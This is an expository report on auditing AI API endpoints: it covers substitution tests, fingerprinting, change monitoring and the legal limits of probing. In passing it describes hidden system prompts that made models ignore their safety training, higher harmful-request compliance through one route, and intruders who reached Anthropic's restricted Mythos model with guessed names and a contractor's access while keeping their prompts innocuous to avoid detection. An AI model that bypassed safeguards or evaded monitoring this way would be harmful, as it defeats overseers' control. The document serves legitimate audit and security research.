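The 11 failures vary in seriousness. In four, the closest match came from a different developer. For instance, two services' GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In the other seven, the closest match was a relative of the advertised model. One service's GPT-5-mini looked most like the full GPT-5, which a service trying to cheat customers would have little reason to substitute. Some of these seven may be due to errors by the tool or differences in settings.

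To measure such mistakes, the researchers built six endpoints, three serving the model they named and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged a correct endpoint in 3% of its decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of the substitutions. On the commercial services, Model Equality Testing found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons, but the result could depend on the prompts. One service's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test with a set of mathematics problems and failed it with a set of science questions.

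Passing an identity test didn't guarantee normal service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint on all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions there was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the authentic model with its reasoning step switched off or cut short to save money. This fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it.

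The audit's 46% figure comes from three popular services the researchers chose, so it doesn't show what share of all reseller endpoints are fraudulent. The researchers don't extend their findings to the other 14 services. Resellers also change suppliers often, so even those three may behave differently now.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper method designed for relays, services that pass a customer's request on to one of many models. The tester repeatedly asks for a simple choice, such as a number, letter or colour from a list. Models have stable preferences in such choices. If the official model picks 7 in 60% of its replies and the relay's model picks it in 20%, they are probably different models.

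The researchers used five prompts. For each prompt, they stored 1,000 official replies as the reference and collected 50 from the endpoint under test, which made 250 test replies across the five prompts. They calculated a p-value for each prompt with a chi-squared test, which compares how often each answer occurs. They then combined the five p-values using a method that gives the most weight to the clearest differences, so that uninformative prompts wouldn't hide a revealing one.

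The researchers tested all 240 combinations of advertised and substitute model among 16 models, with 1,000 trials for each. The test clearly detected the substitute in nearly all of them, even when both models came from the same family. The weakest result was for Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3. For four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the researchers also counted correct decisions, which made up over 99.5% of the total. Testing one of these four with 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, excluding the cost of creating the reference.

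The researchers knew which model each endpoint served, so these results measure the method's accuracy, not how often relay operators substitute models. They also found that changing the system prompt or other settings could make an authentic model fail the test, so a failure is a reason to question the operator but not enough evidence to accuse them of substitution.

### A closed model has no independent reference

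A tester can download an open-weight model and produce a reference sample without trusting any endpoint. For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own endpoint, so Zhang et al. and Miao et al. had to assume that OpenAI's endpoint served the OpenAI model it named.

That assumption is reasonable for judging a reseller, but it makes the test useless for judging the developer. Suppose Calder had served Heron 2 under the name heron-3 from the first day. A tester who collected 250 replies from Calder's interface would have recorded Heron 2's behaviour as the reference for Heron 3. A reseller that passed requests on to Calder would then pass the test, while a reseller that had obtained the real Heron 3 would fail.

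| Comparison | What a difference would suggest | What a match would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An endpoint with an open-weight model's published weights | The provider has altered the model or its settings | Whether the provider uses a lightly quantized version, or a substitute for some requests |
| A reseller with the developer's endpoint | The reseller isn't passing on the developer's service unchanged | Whether the reseller will still do so next week |
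| A cloud platform with the developer's endpoint | The two channels differ in the model, the safeguards or the settings | Whether both channels serve the snapshot that the developer described |
| An endpoint with its own replies from a month ago | Something about the service has changed | Whether the first sample came from the right model |

For the middle two comparisons, the tester should collect both samples at about the same time, with the same prompts and settings. A second sample from the developer's endpoint is a useful control. If the test finds a difference between the developer's two samples, it is too sensitive to ordinary variation to be used to judge a reseller.

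Better statistical methods cannot remove these tests' dependence on the developer. Hardware attestation could link a reply to particular weights, but only if the provider sets it up.

A fair report of a failed test would describe the difference without naming a cause:

On September 14, under the same settings, the reseller's replies to requests for heron-3 differed from those of Calder's own endpoint by more than chance would explain.

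### The same weights can give different replies

All these tests compare replies, which depend on the whole served system: the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing, sampling settings and hardware.

System prompts have a large effect on test results. Zhu and colleagues gave two unaltered models hidden instructions to ignore their safety training, and the rank-based test detected the change almost as reliably as it detected some complete model swaps. Safety filters can block a reply or replace it with a refusal. Routing can send two identical requests to servers with different settings, or to different models.

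Hardware matters less. Processors round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference early in a reply can lead to a different token and then a different sentence, but the overall pattern of replies barely changes. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, their test flagged a difference in fewer than 10% of trials.

Replies under one model name can differ widely between routes. In a small experiment in June 2026, a tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview simultaneously through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. The system prompt and visible settings were identical. Eleven other models graded the replies, and by their median judgement the model complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent to Google.

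To find the cause, the tester turned off Google's adjustable safety filters, which made almost no difference. The tester also compared two routes that OpenRouter labelled as different Google services. Both routes returned the same dated version name, but by a stricter measure of compliance, the model complied with about 27% of the requests on one and a few percent on the other. On OpenRouter, the compliance rate for that dated name also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days.

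A model's explanation of its own behaviour is no more reliable than its answer when asked its name. On one route, about a tenth of the refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the tester's system prompt. The tester couldn't tell whether somebody had added hidden instructions or the model had made the rule up.

The experiment covered only one model name, and the tester took a single reply per request in most runs. When the tester repeated the run through OpenRouter, the model changed its decision on 36 of the 100 requests, although the total stayed at 57. The route labels were OpenRouter's own, so the tester couldn't confirm where the requests went. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that both routes used the same weights, but it shows that neither the name nor the dated version was enough to predict how the service would respond to a harmful request.

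To check a release commitment, a tester therefore has to choose prompts that suit the promise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differ in their safeguards. If a tester asked both to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia, Fable 5's classifiers would rarely activate, and the two might well appear to be the same model. The difference that Anthropic promised to maintain would show up only in replies to requests that the classifiers are meant to stop.

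## Recognising unnamed models and unannounced changes

A tester who compares heron-3 with a reference sample is checking the name the endpoint declares. Developers sometimes let the public try new models under codenames, which leaves the tester no such name to check. Developers also change models without renaming them, and a tester can notice that only by comparing the model's replies over time.

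### Public tests under codenames

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. In late April 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared there and outperformed many of the best-known models, according to ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?*. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* described clues that OpenAI had made it, based on the model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

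The Arena soon removed the model, and two variants with longer names appeared the following week. On May 8, Willison (2024) pointed to a 429 error message that exposed details of OpenAI's platform (*gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*). OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, and its employee William Fedus confirmed that the company had tested a version of it as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Outsiders had therefore identified the developer before the announcement, but the popular guess that the model was GPT-4.5 was wrong.

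A year later, OpenRouter offered a free model called Quasar Alpha to all its users. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) described it as an early version of a model from an unnamed lab, and warned that OpenRouter and the lab would log every prompt and reply. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* noted that the model's labels for tool calls (requests to run an outside program) had the same format as OpenAI's. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that both models were test versions of GPT-4.1.

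| Codename | First known public use | Announcement | Who confirmed the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot, then im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot | By April 29, 2024; the renamed version by May 8 | May 13, 2024, as GPT-4o | William Fedus of OpenAI, for the renamed version |
| Quasar Alpha | April 3, 2025 | April 14, 2025, as GPT-4.1 | OpenRouter |
| Ox Alpha | By August 2026 | None known | Nobody, as far as is known |

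People can use a model widely before they know what it is, as they did with Ox Alpha. The Hugging Face page *Ox Alpha* reports that OpenRouter handled 15.5 trillion tokens for this free model in 30 days, about fifteen times as many as for Claude Fable 5.

These tests make it harder to check a promise tied to "release". OpenRouter told its users that they could try Quasar Alpha "before it's released publicly", although all of them could already use it. By that wording, GPT-4.1 was released on April 14, but counting from first public use gives April 3.

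Suppose Calder had put Heron 3 on a comparison site under the name "marsh-alpha" on August 20. The government's access began on September 3, four weeks before the public launch, but that would have been two weeks after the public first used the model. Calder would have kept a promise to give access before the launch, but not a promise to give it before first public use.

The codenamed model may also differ from the one the developer later sells. A copy of OpenRouter's model listing, *Quasar Alpha*, describes another codenamed model, Bert-Nebulon Alpha, as "an early testing version of Mistral Large 3". According to *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, a study counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The Arena disputes the study. A promise to have a particular snapshot reviewed might not cover any of those variants.

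A tester who wants to compare a codenamed model with the released one has to collect replies while the codenamed model is still available. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, OpenRouter shut down both codenamed endpoints, and requests to them returned a 404. After that, only testers who had saved enough replies from Quasar Alpha could run a two-sample test against GPT-4.1, and everyone else had to rely on OpenRouter's account of how the two models were related.

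### How LLMmap recognises a model

Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify an unnamed model from its replies. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for prompts that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt and settings. Useful prompts included a question about who created the model, a harmful request (because models word their refusals differently), an ethical question and a sentence that mixed several languages. The researchers started with about 50 candidates and chose eight that worked well together.

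LLMmap then works as follows:

1. It sends the eight prompts and collects the replies.
2. A language model converts each prompt and each reply into a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. A small neural network combines the eight pairs.
4. In the closed-set version, the network picks one of 42 known models. In the open-set version, it produces a signature of 384 numbers, and LLMmap looks for the most similar signature in a database.

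To train the network, the researchers ran each model in 75 simulated applications with different system prompts and settings. They then tested the network on applications whose system prompts it hadn't seen in training. The closed-set version was right 95.3% of the time with all eight prompts and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it confused with another company's further-trained version of Llama.

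The open-set version lets a tester add a model by storing its signature, without retraining the network. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by leaving each model out of training in turn and then adding its signature to the database. Accuracy was 81.2% for the left-out models, compared with 91% for models included in training.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Later methods need much shorter replies. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted models in four languages, for example for a random number between 1 and 100, and counted how often each model gave each answer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and stored eight answers to each question as a model's profile.

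Most models give similar answers to such questions, but each has some unusual answers that it tends to repeat. Parikh scores every known model *m* by how likely it was to give the observed answers:

score(*m*) = Σ log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)]

The sum runs over all the answers received. For each one, *N* is the number of answers to the same question in the model's profile, *n* is how many of those match the received answer, and *V* is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. The method picks the model with the highest score.

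Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of its eight profile answers and another never did. If the unnamed model says "petrichor", the first is (6 + 0.1) / (0 + 0.1) = 61 times as likely as the second to have given that answer. Adding 0.1 to each count keeps a single unexpected word from ruling a model out.

The method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, using 40 questions asked once each. Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. Parikh also tested ten known models under random code names on another company's servers. The method identified all ten using every question, and eight using only the best 20. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

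Other recent methods have similar reported figures, but they were tested on different sets of models, so the figures don't show which method is best. Parikh reports that IRIS, which asks for random digits and coin flips, reached 90% accuracy on 45 models with 16 requests. FLIPS, which asks for random sequences of zeros and ones, reached 96% on 237 combinations of model and settings. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes a method that chooses its next prompts based on earlier replies, and reports better results than earlier methods under varied system prompts.

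### A new model isn't on the list

A classifier trained on known models scores each of them and returns the one with the highest score, even if the right model isn't among them. When Quasar Alpha appeared, an outsider could not have had a profile labelled GPT-4.1, because OpenAI hadn't released a model under that name. A fingerprinting tool would have returned whichever older model was most similar.

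Some tools can instead report that a model is unknown, although even a correct report doesn't identify the developer. Pasquini and colleagues added a second classifier that checks whether the replies are too different from every stored signature, and it was right just over 82% of the time. Parikh hasn't tested whether the one-word method can detect unknown models.

The closest match may suggest a model's family, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for identifying known models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test in which LLMmap had to identify the parents of 22 derived models. Its first choice was right for five, and its first three choices included the right parent for eleven. According to Parikh, Bruckner's method assigned models to the correct family 59.5% of the time.

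Models from different developers can also resemble each other. Pasquini and colleagues found that some smaller developers' models produced text identifying them as OpenAI's, usually because the developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 were each other's closest match. Writer hasn't named a base model for Palmyra X5, and Parikh warns that the match doesn't prove one model came from the other.

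Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, explain that replies are limited evidence because a model passes its input through many functions that compress information about its weights. Models with different weights can therefore produce similar text. Shao and colleagues try to recover some of the information about the weights by replacing words in a prompt with near-synonyms and measuring how much the reply changes.

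Technical traces, such as the number of tokens a provider bills for a prompt, also have limits. This number depends on the tokenizer, which related models often share. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test that used these counts to check whether models belonged to the same family. The test worked perfectly during development but gave a result for only half of the new cases. Among the cases with a result, it detected half of the related pairs.

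Token counts are more useful for checking a match with a known model. In Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, the replies of one endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick most resembled those of Google's Gemma 4, and the endpoint usually gave its name as Gemma 4. It billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which are exactly Gemma's counts, whereas Maverick's would have been 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't address the token counts. Outsiders can't make these comparisons for a codenamed new model because they have no reference profile of its replies or token counts.

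Operators can make a model's outputs resemble another model's. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that long conversation histories can also make a model harder to identify, so testers should send probes in fresh sessions.

### Monitoring a named model

In March 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and Willison complained that the only release notes were a single tweet. Someone who missed the tweet could have noticed the change only from the model's replies.

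To detect unannounced changes, a monitor sends the same prompts to an endpoint at regular intervals, with the same settings. The first few rounds show how much the replies vary when nothing has changed, and the monitor sets an alarm threshold above that variation. Unlike fingerprinting, this doesn't require a list of known models, because new replies are compared with the endpoint's earlier ones.

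Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked for unannounced changes very cheaply. Every hour they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, asked for one token in return, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. For each endpoint, they averaged each token's log-probability over 24 requests and again over the next 24, then calculated the average difference between the two sets of averages.

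They raised an alarm only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. If the difference at a steady endpoint averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, twelve standard deviations above the average would be only 0.29, so the threshold would be 1.0. At a noisier endpoint with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold would be 1.5.

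In more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details. The method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, describes a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. The researchers searched for prompts to which a model gives two or more different first tokens even with the randomness switched off, because those tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change to the weights can break this near-tie, after which the model always gives the same first token. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five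 such prompts and three replies per prompt each day.

They found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. This kind of change matters for a release commitment because customers who kept using the old name got another model.

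Other alarms have harmless causes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per round and compares each round with a baseline. In controlled tests it detected a new model, a new version and quantization in the next round, but needed 18 rounds to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In December 2025 it raised an alarm at the provider Parasail, which confirmed it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The monitor had detected a real change, but Parasail hadn't announced or installed a new model.

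Even choosing a baseline can be difficult. For one Kimi model, Leshin and colleagues found no changes at the developer's own endpoint, but nearly every round at DeepInfra triggered an alarm. When an endpoint is that unstable, an alarm is weak evidence that the provider has replaced the model.

Running such a monitor takes time and money. *You've Changed* (2025), which describes another test that compares text samples from different dates, therefore suggests community-run "observatories" that collect and share replies. Shared records would also help people who start looking only after they suspect a change, when it is too late to collect a baseline.

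### False alarms over many tests

A monitor that runs for months will raise false alarms even if each test is strict. Suppose it runs one test a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, the tests are independent, and the model never changes. The chance of no false alarm on a given day is 0.99, so the chance of at least one in 100 days is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A single alarm in that period is therefore poor evidence of a change. With 50 endpoints, the monitor would average about 50 false alarms over the same 100 days.

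One correction is to divide the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm over 100 tests below 5%, each test needs a significance level of 0.05%. This makes small changes harder to detect, because the replies must differ much more to reach significance.

A cheaper precaution is to repeat the test with new replies after every alarm. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, both will give a false alarm on about one day in 10,000, so the risk over 100 days falls to about 1%. But this calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the monitor compares every day's replies with the same unrepresentative baseline, it can raise false alarms day after day, and repeating the test won't reveal the mistake.

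The 2026 study of tied prompts counted a change only if the replies stayed different for at least four days, because a difference on a single day could be chance. In a simplified case where each prompt has two equally likely answers, three replies to a prompt will all agree a quarter of the time, and this will happen for all five prompts on about one day in 1,000. The study made about 1,200 daily checks (53 endpoints over 23 days), so it could expect roughly one such coincidence, but four in a row at the same endpoint would be extremely unlikely.

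Leshin and colleagues instead combine evidence across rounds using e-values, scores that average no more than 1 when nothing has changed. A standard formula converts a p-value *p* into the e-value 1/(2√*p*), so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. If the rounds are independent, the monitor can multiply their e-values and raise an alarm when the product reaches 100. Three rounds in a row with a p-value of 0.01 would trigger the alarm, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. If nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitoring continues.

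The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged endpoints when a tester checks many at once. Parikh used it with a 5% limit to compare 96 endpoints with other providers' endpoints for the same models, and flagged 22. Chance can explain only about one of those, but 18 of the 22 still matched their named models. Some of these differences arose because some providers had switched reasoning on and others had switched it off.

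## Security, legal and ethical limits of probing

In February 2026, people compared Google Cloud's 403 reply for claude-sonnet-5 with its 404 reply for an invented name and inferred that Google Cloud had probably registered the model. Attackers have long compared error messages in the same way to find out which usernames exist on a website, and security engineers treat the difference as a fault. An auditor who uses this method relies on a difference that the provider may have good reason to remove, and the auditor may sometimes be breaking a contract or a law.

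### Why two different refusals count as a leak

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry on "observable response discrepancy", *CWE-204*, covers software whose replies differ in a way that reveals its internal state to someone who isn't entitled to know it. The example is a login page that shows "unknown username" when a name doesn't exist and "incorrect password" when it does. An attacker can try names until the second message appears, and then needs only the password to log in.

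The usual remedy is to give the same reply in both cases, such as "incorrect username or password". GitHub, a site where programmers store code, does this for private projects. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, a request for a private project without the right credentials gets a 404 instead of a 403, to avoid confirming that the project exists. A cloud platform could likewise give the same reply for heron-3 and an invented name like heron-99.

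The replies have to match in more than the status code. ZAP, a free tool that scans websites for weaknesses, looks for differences in page titles, headers and redirects. Rapid7 (2017), a security company, adds the time a server takes to respond. Suppose the platform returns an identical 404 for both names, but takes 20 milliseconds to find that heron-99 isn't registered and 35 to find the record for heron-3 and check the account's permission. Someone who times a few hundred requests for each name can still tell them apart.

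An error message can also reveal that a model exists when the status code doesn't. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, Willison (2026) got a 404 with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available", followed by advice to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic wanted customers to know that Fable 5 was unavailable, but a similar message about an unannounced model would disclose its existence as clearly as a 403.

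### Who loses from a uniform reply

A model's name is less useful to an attacker than a username, because the attacker still needs the key of an approved account. Hiding the name mainly protects the provider's launch plans, though it also removes one clue that a thief could use.

Ambiguous 404 errors inconvenience ordinary customers too. GitHub's documentation lists many things to check when an existing project returns a 404, including an expired key, a missing permission and a mistyped address.

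A uniform error deprives the public of sightings like the one in February, but that loss is fairly small for checking release commitments. A sighting shows at most that someone has registered a name, while most of these promises depend on who could use a model and when, or on what the company had published by then. An approved customer of Heron 3 can still get an answer from the model and record the time. A provider that hides its unreleased names could also publish a dated log of when it opened each model to outsiders, including selected groups. That would be much better evidence than an error code, although no general rule requires it.

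### Four acts and the law

An auditor can read public pages, send ordinary requests from their own account, guess names in bulk, or use someone else's access. Provider terms and computer-misuse laws treat these acts very differently.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded authorized access, because a user does so only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an auditor with a working API key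 violates the Act by running a test that their contract forbids.

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed. Someone in London who requests Mythos 5 from an unapproved account, hoping for an answer, could therefore commit an offence even though Anthropic's server refuses the request.

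Provider terms are contracts, so breaking them more often leads to a closed account or a civil claim than to a prosecution. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from reverse engineering its services or getting around rate limits and other restrictions. Anthropic's commercial terms also barred reverse engineering. A provider could argue that this ban covers fingerprinting, although a test that identifies a model reveals very little about how it works. Terms change, so an auditor should save the version in force on the day of the test.

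| Act | Provider terms | US law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages | A site may restrict automated copying | Probably lawful | Normally lawful, since publication implies consent; less clear for files left open by mistake |
| Ordinary requests under one's own account | Allowed within the usage rules | Lawful, unless a court treats a breach of contract as unauthorized access | Lawful while the tester stays within what the account permits |
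| Guessing names in bulk | Likely to break rules on limits and restrictions | Unsettled | Risky, especially if the tester hopes to reach a closed model |
| Using someone else's access | A breach, usually by the lender as well | Probably a crime | Probably a crime |

Collecting public data can break a contract even when it doesn't violate computer crime law. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

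In the best-known American case on bulk guessing, Daniel Spitler and Andrew Auernheimer found in 2010 that an AT&T server returned an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the serial number of the device's SIM card. Spitler's program guessed numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. In 2014 an appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never decided whether the guessing was a crime. Model names are much less sensitive than email addresses, but the technique for guessing them is similar.

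Even a minor test of a website can lead to a conviction in Britain. In 2004 Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, gave money to a tsunami appeal, began to suspect that its website was fraudulent, and tested the site by altering the web address. He did no damage, but a London court convicted him in 2005 and fined him £400.

American law is clearer on using someone else's login. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a man's associates had used a current employee's login, with the employee's consent, after the company had revoked their own access. An appeals court upheld the man's conviction, ruling that the employee's consent didn't make the access lawful.

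### Protection for good-faith research

Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Its policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. An auditor who wants to know when a model became available isn't looking for a flaw, so the policy may not apply. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. In December 2025, Britain's Computer Misuse Act had no defence for good-faith research, but ministers said they were considering one.

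In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers need both promises because a suspended account can end a study without a lawsuit. According to Anti-Abuse, Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for people who find jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. A programme like this may not cover tests of unreleased model names. That depends on its written scope, and the safest course is to get written permission for the planned requests.

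### The borrowed access to Mythos

In April 2026, a few people broke into Anthropic's Mythos model by combining guesswork with someone else's access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that they belonged to a private online forum and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that one of them had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a contractor. The group then had to find the model.

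The unauthorized users of Claude Mythos guessed its online location from the naming formats of earlier Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They had learned those formats from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. The predictable name helped the intruders, but it would have been of little use without the contractor's permission.

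The evidence that the group had the model was good. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a contractor's systems and had no sign that the activity had spread further. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks and asked for simple things like websites, partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. An auditor who did the same to prove that a restricted model could leak would be using access that Anthropic had given to someone else, even if the prompts were harmless.

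### Claude Oceanus, June 2026

The Claude Console is the website where Anthropic's customers manage their API keys and try out models. On June 3, 2026, the identifier claude-oceanus-v1-p appeared there, according to TestingCatalog (2026), which tracks unreleased AI products. Red teamers, whom a company invites to look for flaws in a model, reportedly got access at about the same time. Over the next two days, people posted outputs that they attributed to Oceanus. TestingCatalog warned that nobody had independently confirmed the claims about the model's quality.

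Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s Claude Oceanus-v1-p Opens to Red Team Testing* (2026) alleged that within hours someone had resold access through a China-based proxy service for $16 per million input tokens, and that Anthropic had paused access for the wider group of testers while it investigated. The article doesn't identify the seller and is inconsistent about the timing. It first says the compromise happened before the evaluation formally began, but later says the resale happened after testers had access.

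VPN Central's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* checked each claim and found no announcement, model card or price for Oceanus, and no statement from Anthropic confirming the resale or the pause. Anthropic had confirmed only surrounding facts, such as the existence of Mythos Preview and the expansion of Project Glasswing.

TestingCatalog expected a launch in the second half of June, reasoning that red-team access usually comes a week or two before wider release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, six days after the sighting. Oceanus may well have been a working name for the model behind both, but Anthropic isn't known to have confirmed this.

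Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. If the reported resale price is right, buyers paid 60% more than the official price a week later. They also had little way to check what they had bought, because only Anthropic and its testers could have had authentic Oceanus outputs to compare against.

### The Mythos documents, March 2026

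A simpler mistake exposed the documents that revealed Mythos in March. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reports that Anthropic kept material for its website in a content management system (software for preparing and publishing web pages) where every file was public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve unpublished drafts without logging in. Close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages were accessible this way.

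Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material. Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on March 26 and published that night, after Anthropic had closed access. Anthropic blamed "human error" and confirmed that it was already testing a new model with early-access customers. So some outsiders had Mythos by March 26, at least twelve days before the announcement on April 7.

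The March documents are much better evidence than the Oceanus reports, although neither episode was an audit, since nobody was checking a release commitment. Fortune had the drafts, an independent researcher examined them, and Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. The evidence for Oceanus is a name on a screen and an allegation that the company hasn't confirmed.

The March files also show why an auditor shouldn't download every file they can access. Some had nothing to do with when Anthropic would release a model, including a document about a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave.

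### Harm to other people

Publicising an unannounced model name, such as claude-oceanus-v1-p, could help impersonators attract customers who want the model and can't get it from the developer. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that offered Claude models for 5–15% of the official price by pooling accounts with free cloud credits. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. The operator of such a service can read every prompt.

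Audits of resellers carry some of the same risks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that some resellers' accounts were obtained with stolen credit cards, and that operators collect prompts and replies to sell as training data. An auditor who buys access may be paying a fraudster and may have the prompts resold, so the auditor should buy only as much access as the test needs and put nothing private in the prompts.

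Rumours can also cost investors money. In March, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to go public later that year. Investors may act on a supposed launch date long before anyone can check it, and the February reports about Sonnet 5 were wrong by almost five months. Someone who publishes a sighting should state that it doesn't predict a launch, and shouldn't trade on the sighting before publishing it.

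### Mistaking an auditor for an attacker

Careful audits can show the same patterns that providers look for when detecting abuse. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training their own models, a practice called distillation. It described repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. A monitor that sends the same prompts at the same hour from several accounts shows some of these patterns.

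The smallest of the three campaigns involved over 150,000 exchanges, at least 600 times as many as the 250 requests in the relay test by Miao and colleagues. But an automated system might still block a small audit, especially if the auditor spreads it across accounts to avoid a limit.

An account ban would be obvious, but some defences can distort a test without stopping it. Rapid7 notes that certain firewalls answer bulk username guessing with a negative reply whether or not the name is valid. A tester who triggered similar protection on a model endpoint could record a released model as absent. iTnews reports that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made the model less useful, without notifying the user, when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier model. If an auditor's prompts triggered that safeguard by mistake, a fingerprint test could report a different model even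 though the weights were the same.

Fraud has already made access harder for honest researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for security research programmes because fraudsters had often used them to gain access. By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%. Careless probing gives providers another reason to restrict accounts and hide model names, which leaves outsiders with less access and information for checking release commitments.

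### A conduct rule for auditors

The rule has five parts:

1. **Use only accounts you are entitled to use.** Register them truthfully, follow their terms, and don't borrow a key or accept a tester's login. An invited tester should ask the provider before using that access for an audit.
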